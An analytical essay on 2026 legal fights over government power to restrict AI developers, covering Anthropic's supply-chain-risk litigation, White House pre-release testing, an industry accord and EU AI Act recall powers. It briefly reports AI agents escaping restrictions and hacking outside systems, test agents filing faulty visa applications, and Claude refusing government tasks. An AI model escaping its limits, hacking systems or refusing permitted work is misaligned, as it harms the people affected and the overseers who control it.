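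The older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, arose from Congress's concern in 2010 that foreign suppliers could insert malicious code or counterfeit parts into military systems. Congress passed the second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both let the Defense Secretary exclude a supplier from certain purchases if he determines in writing that this is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The statutes define a supply chain risk in similar terms, but the outcomes of the two cases depended on the differences.

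| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What it may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Target | a national security system | covered information-technology products |
| Effect on the target's function | surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise "degrade" | surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise "manipulate" |
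| Court that heard Anthropic | federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

Judge Lin ruled on the first statute on 27 August. She read it as covering covert acts and hacking, not a contract term that a supplier openly insists on. Michael had argued in his assessment that the two restrictions met the definition because they gave Anthropic an "operational veto". In court the government added that Anthropic's hostile public statements, and an executive's question about how the military had used Claude in one operation, suggested that the company might turn to sabotage. Lin found nothing to support that inference. She wrote that the government's reading would let the department designate any supplier it considered too arrogant or difficult to trust.

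Michael had also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The company gave evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new version first. The government did not contest this. It argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version, but Lin observed that many of the military's software suppliers could do the same.

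She also found procedural faults. Hegseth had declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but neither his file nor his letters to Congress discussed any. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Hegseth had relied on one from the official negotiating the contract.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the second statute on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. He thought Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, but held that the 2018 wording did not require one. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control" and said that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Anthropic's quotations from the opinion, repeated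 in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Under a common rule of interpretation, a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific words before it. Because "or otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she would have limited the phrase to deliberately subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces, even in good faith, a lawful restriction the government dislikes.

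Henderson's reading seems stronger. The majority is right that "any person" is wider than "an adversary", but that phrase only covers who can create the risk, not what they must do to create it. An American company with no foreign ties can also commit sabotage. If any change to a product's function counts as manipulation, it is hard to see why Congress put "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function". Still, Congress could have reused the older wording in 2018 but chose a more neutral verb, which gives the majority a respectable argument.

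The courts also described the restrictions differently. Lin treated the two exceptions as contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce, while the majority focused on what the company had trained into the model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority also cited times Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic later fixed those problems. Lin's order describes one such refusal, in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. She found no sign that the agency thought the limits malicious or even careless.

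This difference matters to every frontier developer, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests is one of the main ways to make it safe. Under the D.C. Circuit's interpretation, officials can use those refusals as a ground for excluding the developer from defence work. They must still find a danger to national security and rule out less intrusive measures, but the majority required little to meet the second condition. It accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slower review of each system that used Claude.

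### Punishment for speech or a failed negotiation?

A company that claims retaliation under the First Amendment has to prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. If the company proves all this, the government must show that it would have done the same without the speech, not just that it could have.

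Courts give the government more room to restrict speech when it acts as an employer or a customer, weighing its administrative interests against the value of the speech. Lin held that this more lenient test did not apply to a government-wide ban and a boycott, and that the government would fail it anyway.

Both courts agreed that Anthropic's public arguments about surveillance and weapons were protected and that the government had harmed the company, but they disagreed about the government's motive. Lin relied on the officials' words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had written that the risk increased when the company began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The military had also accepted the two restrictions for about two years without calling them a security risk. The D.C. Circuit found no causal connection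 between the company's speech and the designation, because Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment and the department acted only after the negotiations failed.

Each court used the continuing talks to support its conclusion. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded from this that the department did not really fear sabotage. The D.C. Circuit thought that officials determined to punish Amodei's opinions would not have kept pursuing a contract after he published them.

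The ultimatum of 24 February supports the D.C. Circuit's ruling, because Hegseth told Anthropic that it could avoid the designation by accepting a clause and did not ask it to stop talking. Michael's assessment supports Lin's ruling, because he named the company's behaviour in the press as a reason for the designation. The government probably had both motives. The department might well have excluded Anthropic from defence work for refusing the clause even if the company had stayed silent, but it is much harder to believe that the President would have banned it from the whole government if the quarrel had stayed private. This makes the two rulings easier to reconcile, since Lin was judging the wider campaign and the D.C. Circuit a narrower exclusion.

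Neither court held that the First Amendment protects the restrictions themselves, as opposed to Anthropic's statements about them. If a department quietly dropped a supplier over its safeguards, the decision would be much harder to challenge on First Amendment grounds.

### Notice before the decision

The Fifth Amendment guarantees due process, which normally means notice and a chance to respond before the government acts. Damage to a company's reputation doesn't trigger that right unless the company also loses a legal right. Lin found that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation by labelling it an adversary and had taken away its right to compete for federal work.

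She also found that a hearing could have changed the result, because the main danger in Michael's assessment came from a misunderstanding of how Claude works that Anthropic could easily have corrected. The government had shown no emergency that would justify acting before a hearing, and it already controlled when any new version of Claude went into its systems.

The 2018 statute lets an official delay notice when national security is urgently at stake. Hegseth found that it was, and the D.C. Circuit accepted his finding. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the majority pointed to the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute. The court also considered it enough that Anthropic could respond after the designation, since its response had not changed Hegseth's mind. That reasoning favours an official who has already decided. Lin had rejected a similar argument, holding that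 a secretary's commitment to his decision does not prove that better information would have made no difference.

The D.C. Circuit doubted that the designation had harmed Anthropic much, noting that investors reportedly valued the company at over $900 billion afterwards. Lin gave little weight to the company's growth because she had suspended the challenged measures in March. But her injunction didn't cover the designation under the 2018 statute. The D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend that designation in April, referring to a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic could evidently survive an exclusion from defence work alone, but a smaller developer might have removed the restrictions.

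### Where the cases stand

Both judgments can stand because they concern different statutes. Lin set aside the older designation and the boycott. She also barred most of the agencies covered by the injunction request from carrying out Trump's ban, but did not require any agency to buy from Anthropic. The exclusion under the 2018 statute remains in force, so contractors still have to keep Claude out of defence contracts that incorporate the exclusion. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government was likely to appeal Lin's ruling, but the National Law Review later reported no further action in that case after the permanent injunction.

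Like the steel companies that sued President Truman, Anthropic argued that neither Congress nor the Constitution gave the President power to issue his order. Lin rejected this broader claim, holding that the company's passing references to purchasing statutes were not enough to prove it. Another president could therefore order agencies to stop using a developer's models and defend the order more easily, as long as he had not announced it as a punishment.

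On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that no company could keep a promise of safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (quoted in MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

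On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance for the circuit, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought one likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

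### The Defense Production Act threat

Hegseth made his other threat but never carried it out. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended the February meeting, and the government did not dispute her account of it. Lin treated the threat as evidence against the designation, reasoning that a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to it. That inference is fair but not conclusive, because a department can worry about a supplier's terms precisely because it depends on the supplier's product.

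The Act's power to prioritize contracts lets the government make a company accept a defence order and fill it before other customers' orders. The Pentagon could probably use this power to demand access to a version of Claude that Anthropic already sells, and to have its requests served first when computing capacity is short.

It is less clear whether the Pentagon could use the Act to remove contract terms. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company may normally reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government would reply that the phrase concerns ordinary commercial conditions, because otherwise a supplier could refuse any priority order by writing restrictions into its contracts. The regulations also let the Commerce Department direct a company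 to accept an order it could normally refuse.

An order to retrain Claude would be even more doubtful. The same regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, and a model without its trained refusals is arguably a different product. Anthropic could also object under the First Amendment that the government was forcing it to change what the model expresses. But if the two restrictions exist only in the contract, as Lin described them, and not in the model itself, the Pentagon could instead order the existing model and ask a court to disregard the two clauses.

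The Act matters for safety decisions mainly because an official might use it to override a developer's refusal to supply a model. Wilfully disobeying a valid order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, so a developer in Anthropic's position would have a strong reason to seek court protection before refusing.

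## White House testing requests and the September 2026 accord

In late June 2026, while export controls kept two Anthropic models offline, White House officials asked OpenAI to hold back its newest model. They cited no statute and announced no penalty, and OpenAI agreed. The Trump administration relied on informal influence again in a voluntary scheme for testing models before release and in an accord under which six companies promised to regulate themselves.

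### Testing before release

President Trump signed the executive order behind the testing scheme on 2 June. He had planned to sign a similar draft on 21 May but pulled back over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Next Web reported that the earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

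1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building will be covered.
3. If it will, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sending the model to other trusted partners.
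4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30-day period comes before the release to partners, which may happen well before the public launch. The threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not meet it.

Trump also wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. But the order expressly preserves officials' powers under other laws, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could use export law against Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order's text. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form but noted how much it set up, including the NSA's benchmarks and a government-managed review window.

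In a policy paper published the same day, OpenAI argued that CAISI, the Commerce Department's civilian testing body, should do the testing, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). The order gives Commerce only a consulting role.

Officials finished the detailed framework by the August deadline but refused to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). White House staff briefed invited companies on 4 August, and Fortune (2026) reported that those companies agreed to the arrangement.

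Most public information about the framework's contents comes from *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026), which cites unnamed sources briefed on the White House meetings. They said that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, and only those that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the models stay in high-security storage, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses them. Various officials take part in the review, and no single agency is in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

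The framework leaves out open models, for which testing before release matters most because nobody can recall them afterward. Reviewing a nearly finished model also comes too late for decisions about training and internal use, the stages when OpenAI's agents broke out of their restrictions.

On 9 September, groups ranging from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity asked Trump to publish the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that some parts might have to stay secret but wanted to see the standards, requirements and structure. They feared that sharing the rules with only the largest companies would help entrench them. Secrecy may also weaken the scheme, because companies that know too little about it may not take part, as Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported. CBS News' *White House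 framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished the day after the letter.

### The limit on GPT-5.6

Before the framework existed, the White House's science and technology office and the office of its cyber director asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, a reference to Anthropic's Mythos 5.

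Neither office licenses AI models, and no report identified a law that obliged OpenAI to agree. The June order could not have provided the authority to compel it, because Trump had ruled out using the order for mandatory clearance. But Lutnick, who had power over exports, discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

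OpenAI announced a limited release on 26 June. Access would go to 20 partners at first, according to Quartz (2026), and Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving it customer by customer. He wrote that this was "not our preferred long term model" and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that OpenAI's executives could not explain how the White House decided which customers to approve. In a CNN report republished by Hiru News, a source said OpenAI had accepted the limit as a path to a public launch.

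CAISI then tested the model, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission for the general release of GPT-5.6, which followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. Axios's *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) also quotes a White House official who denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies."

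This is legally accurate, because OpenAI could have released the model without breaking any rule that officials had identified. But it describes what happened poorly, because OpenAI was sending the government names of customers and waiting for approval, and it did not launch publicly until the testing was over.

The request also divided Trump's allies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still his adviser, had defended the export order against Anthropic but now warned that restricting access to American models risked abandoning the President's own strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). A lawyer for the free-speech group FIRE told The National (2026) that the government's moves were a "power grab".

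### Four layers of self-policing

Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, after a summer in which AI agents had hacked outside systems. The executives came from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

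The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to keep models from hacking other systems.
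2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The accord covers more than the June order, including training and more kinds of danger, but it sets no penalties or deadlines. Each company chooses its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The reports go to the company's board, and the accord does not require sharing them with officials or the public.

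The accord also gives no one the right to stop a release. A board committee that learns of a serious fault must make sure the company fixes it, but the accord doesn't require the company to keep the model off the market in the meantime. A committee's independence depends partly on who picks the directors, and at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". The signatories left open whether Congress should eventually turn the four layers into law.

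The accord may still have some legal effect. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* repeats a suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against a company that breaks its public promises. The FTC can pursue companies that deceive consumers, and it would have a strong case against a signatory that falsely claimed to have an outside auditor. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", a word the accord doesn't define. A first violation also usually leads to an order to stop the deception, with fines only if the company disobeys.

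Working together also exposes the companies to antitrust risk. They agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over an alleged agreement to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Rivals who agree to delay their products may be illegally restricting competition. They wouldn't need such an agreement if a statute required each of them to delay.

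### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Its other leaders include the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the risk assessment used to blacklist Anthropic.

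The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due at the start of February 2027. Its charter calls for dealing with threats without overregulating, and Clayton had already rejected a pause in developing more advanced models, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

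At its first meeting, in October, the Force set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability. The President's science advisory council, led by Sacks, will study the risks, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. On 5 November, the Justice Department announced a task force that will coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), prosecutors may have to notify the department's task force before they open a case.

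On 17 October, Clayton said that the Force was considering mandatory incident reporting. He gave the example of Anthropic, a signatory of the accord, whose agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. "We immediately told Anthropic, you need to get in there" and help those affected, he said, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. He didn't name a law that let him give that instruction.

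Outsiders can't easily check how far the six signatories have carried out the accord, because it doesn't require them to name an auditor, announce a board committee or publish any findings.

### Why companies comply without an order

A company that turns down a White House request has to consider its other dealings with the government. Anthropic lost defence work after refusing a contract clause, and the Commerce Department used a private letter to stop it from serving foreign users. Clayton's Force includes officials with influence over intelligence, Pentagon technology and consumer protection, and the Justice Department can investigate. A developer may keep these powers in mind even if no official mentions them.

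The Cato Institute concluded that developers who refuse the "pseudo-voluntary" tests will probably face retaliation. The Anthropic export case is weak evidence for that, because Anthropic says it had cooperated with government testing before the release and the department imposed controls anyway. A developer could just as well conclude that cooperation offers little protection. But the case does show that officials can find a legal tool at short notice, which gives a developer with a launch planned for next week good reason to avoid provoking them.

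Developers also benefit from complying. The three companies that commented on the draft framework had a chance to shape it, while companies not invited to the August briefing didn't know what the framework contained. A developer that accepts voluntary duties may also persuade Congress that stricter laws, such as the bills that would make testing compulsory, are unnecessary.

Some of the cooperation is probably sincere. The NSA knows things about foreign hackers that OpenAI doesn't, so a developer that fears misuse of its model has reason to want the agency's help. According to Axios' source, OpenAI was working with the administration on GPT-5.6 before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of a similar order can't explain all of its behaviour.

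### Persuasion and coercion

Officials may criticise companies and ask them to change their behaviour. But the First Amendment forbids officials to suppress speech by threatening to use the government's power, even if they never issue an order. The Supreme Court established this rule in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles that it thought unsuitable for young people. It couldn't ban a book, but it thanked the distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited the distributors to ask what they had done about the titles.

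One distributor withdrew the books, and four publishers sued. The Court held that the commission was running a system of censorship, because people don't lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats". It also objected that no judge supervised the lists.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to be lenient with the insurance market Lloyd's over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that these facts, if true, would violate the First Amendment. The test is whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Relevant factors include the official's wording, tone and regulatory power, any mention of consequences, and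 how the recipient understood the message.

*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month later, shows how hard such a claim can be to bring. Two states and five social-media users sued, alleging that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts, many of them about COVID-19. The Court ruled against them 6–3 without deciding whether the pressure was coercive. It found that the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts, and that the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the government caused particular removals or was likely to cause more.

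Under the *Vullo* factors, the GPT-5.6 request falls between persuasion and coercion. No report describes a threat, and the two offices that made the request had no licensing power over OpenAI. But Lutnick had that power and had used it against OpenAI's closest competitor 12 days before he spoke to Altman. *Bantam Books* suggests that an official in that position can be coercive even when speaking politely. A court would give great weight to what he said on 24 June and to any evidence that OpenAI feared an export order.

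OpenAI would also have to show that the officials were suppressing speech. Courts haven't settled whether releasing a model is protected speech, and the officials were apparently worried about hacking rather than opinions. A request to hold back a model until it stopped criticising the President would be far easier to challenge.

OpenAI would have less trouble proving causation than the plaintiffs in *Murthy* did, because Altman told his staff that the company was limiting the release at the government's request. But the limit ended within two weeks, so to get an injunction, OpenAI would have to show that officials were likely to request another. Damages are even less likely, since the Supreme Court has refused to allow First Amendment retaliation suits for damages against individual federal officers.

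Without a constitutional claim, OpenAI would have had little basis for a lawsuit. Courts normally review only agency decisions that have legal consequences, and the White House could have argued that it had made none. On the public evidence, OpenAI would probably have lost, and it had no obvious reason to sue once its model was on sale.

### Speed without a right of appeal

Supporters of the voluntary approach can cite its speed in June. Officials considered a model dangerous and had no finished framework or clearly applicable statute, yet they arranged further tests and a limited release within days. A regulator that had to write rules and hold hearings first could not have done that. Officials can also change the tests as models change, and developers may share more with people who aren't building a legal case against them. Clayton wants a "candid and comprehensive" exchange with the companies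 for similar reasons.

If GPT-5.6 had been as dangerous as officials feared, a 13-day delay would have been worthwhile. The Cato Institute, which generally opposes heavy regulation, praised the September accord because companies can adapt their controls and choose auditors without waiting for government licensing.

Cato objects to the government's side of the bargain. In its view, the testing scheme had become a "licensing system in disguise" without the protections of a real one. A regulator set up by Congress has defined powers, gives public reasons for its decisions and allows companies to appeal. OpenAI had none of these protections when it submitted its customers' names. Cato considered the scheme worse than even the Food and Drug Administration's approval process, which it dislikes, because that agency has to make technical decisions about specific risks.

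Cato probably gives statutory regulators too much credit, since it also complains that the Food and Drug Administration can add reviews for political reasons. There is a decent case for keeping the cyber tests secret, because publishing them might help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. But officials could keep the test questions classified and still publish who makes the decision, how long it may take and what a developer can do if it disagrees.

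Even a published framework would not give developers rights they could enforce against the government, because Trump's June order includes a standard clause that rules out such rights. If officials kept a model for 60 days instead of 30, or refused a trusted partner without giving a reason, the developer could complain or withdraw, but it could not ask a judge to enforce the order.

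## The European Commission's powers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 expressly allows the European Commission to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the developer can challenge the decision in court. By contrast, when OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the White House's request, it had no published procedure to rely on and no formal decision to appeal. The Commission has held its power since 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent developers formal questions, but no restriction of a model had become public. Day to day, the Act works as binding oversight, but the power to take a model off the market adds an element of formal subordination.

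### Which models pose systemic risk

The relevant part of the Act covers general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Many companies besides the frontier developers have trained such a model.

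The strictest duties apply only to models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model can enter this class in two ways.

- It has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the general threshold.
- The Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific experts. It can consider benchmark results, for example, or the number of business users in the EU.

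The first test is practical because a developer can count operations in advance, while a model's abilities are harder to know early. The legislators accepted, in a recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, that people may understand a model's full abilities better once it is on the market. But the number of operations is a crude measure of danger, because better training methods can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. The Commission can use the second route to catch such a model, and it is reviewing the 10²⁵ threshold.

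Article 52 of the Act (reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2024) requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the systemic-risk threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument.

### Four duties and a voluntary code

Every provider of a general-purpose model (the Act's term for the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. These are the duties in Article 53. Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties:

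1. Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it fail or misbehave.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks that "may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model.
3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay, along with possible remedies.
4. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

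The Commission expects providers to deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Publishing a model's weights does not exempt the provider from these duties.

Article 55 does not specify how much risk is too much. The code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published on 10 July 2025, adds some detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

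Under the safety chapter, a signatory writes a safety framework, gives it to the Commission's AI Office, and commits to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. This commitment is closer to the pause Anthropic once promised than anything in Anthropic's current policy. But the signatory is the first to judge whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria from its own framework.

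The code is voluntary. Under Article 55(2), a provider can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a harmonised technical standard. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Meta refused to sign in July 2025.

Signing a code of practice doesn't protect a company from enforcement. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, says that codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory complies with the Act. It also removes the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act. The main legal advantage of signing is that the Commission must take the company's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

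### From an expert alert to a recall

The Commission has a panel of 60 independent scientists to warn it about dangerous models. Under Article 90, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. At least a simple majority of the members, 31 of the 60, must agree to the alert (SpringLex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025). The Commission may then investigate after informing the AI Board, where the member states sit, but it doesn't have to act on the alert. It can also act without an alert.

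The European Commission normally starts an investigation by asking the provider for information. Under Article 91 of the Commission's consolidated text of the Act, it can request the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It can also seek information for the scientific panel if the panel makes a well-founded request. The Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. The provider must reply. Its lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for their mistakes.

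If the company's answers are insufficient for judging compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the Board. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an expert alert, without first finding the company's answers insufficient. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access through an API (the interface software uses to send requests to a model) or by other technical means, including access to source code.

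In July 2026, the Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specified that this access can include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the company's employees have. Officials can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, so that its developers don't see the test questions. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider shared ownership or staff and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object that an expert lacks independence or competence.

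The last step is a demand for action. Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with the duties in Articles 53 and 54;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level;
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

Read literally, the Act sets the loosest condition for the harshest measure, because it expressly requires a prior evaluation only when the Commission demands that a developer reduce a risk. The difference is probably smaller in practice, because EU law's general principle of proportionality would require the Commission to explain why a milder measure wasn't enough, and it could hardly do that convincingly without testing the model. Withdrawal and recall are much the same for a model that runs on the developer's own servers.

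The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a company before asking it for information, access or measures, but the company has no right to one. If the company offers, during a dialogue about measures, to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by a formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. It can reopen the matter if the company breaks the commitment, if the decision rested on misleading information, or if the risk changes significantly. Anthropic's promises to Commerce Secretary Lutnick in June had a similar purpose but vaguer terms for reopening the matter.

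### Fines and urgent orders

The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request under Article 93. Article 101 caps the fine at 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion, or about eleven days' revenue. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

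The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act, answering its questions falsely or not at all, refusing to give it access to a model, or failing to carry out a measure it requested. It must first find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. In setting the amount, it must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, so a fine could be lower than the €1.5 billion maximum.

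A developer might decide that keeping a very profitable model on sale is worth a fine of eleven days' revenue. The Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems (the finished products) if the same company or group also developed the underlying model. A typical example is a frontier developer's chatbot built on its own model. The Office can inspect the company's premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover, which is about €6.8 million a day for the €50 billion company. These powers enforce the rules on AI systems, such as labelling and the list of banned uses, but don't directly enforce a demand to recall a model under Article 93. The Act sets out no comparable daily penalty for refusing such a demand.

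The procedural rules from July let the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case for a fine. To do so, it must find prima facie (on first appearances) that the company has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

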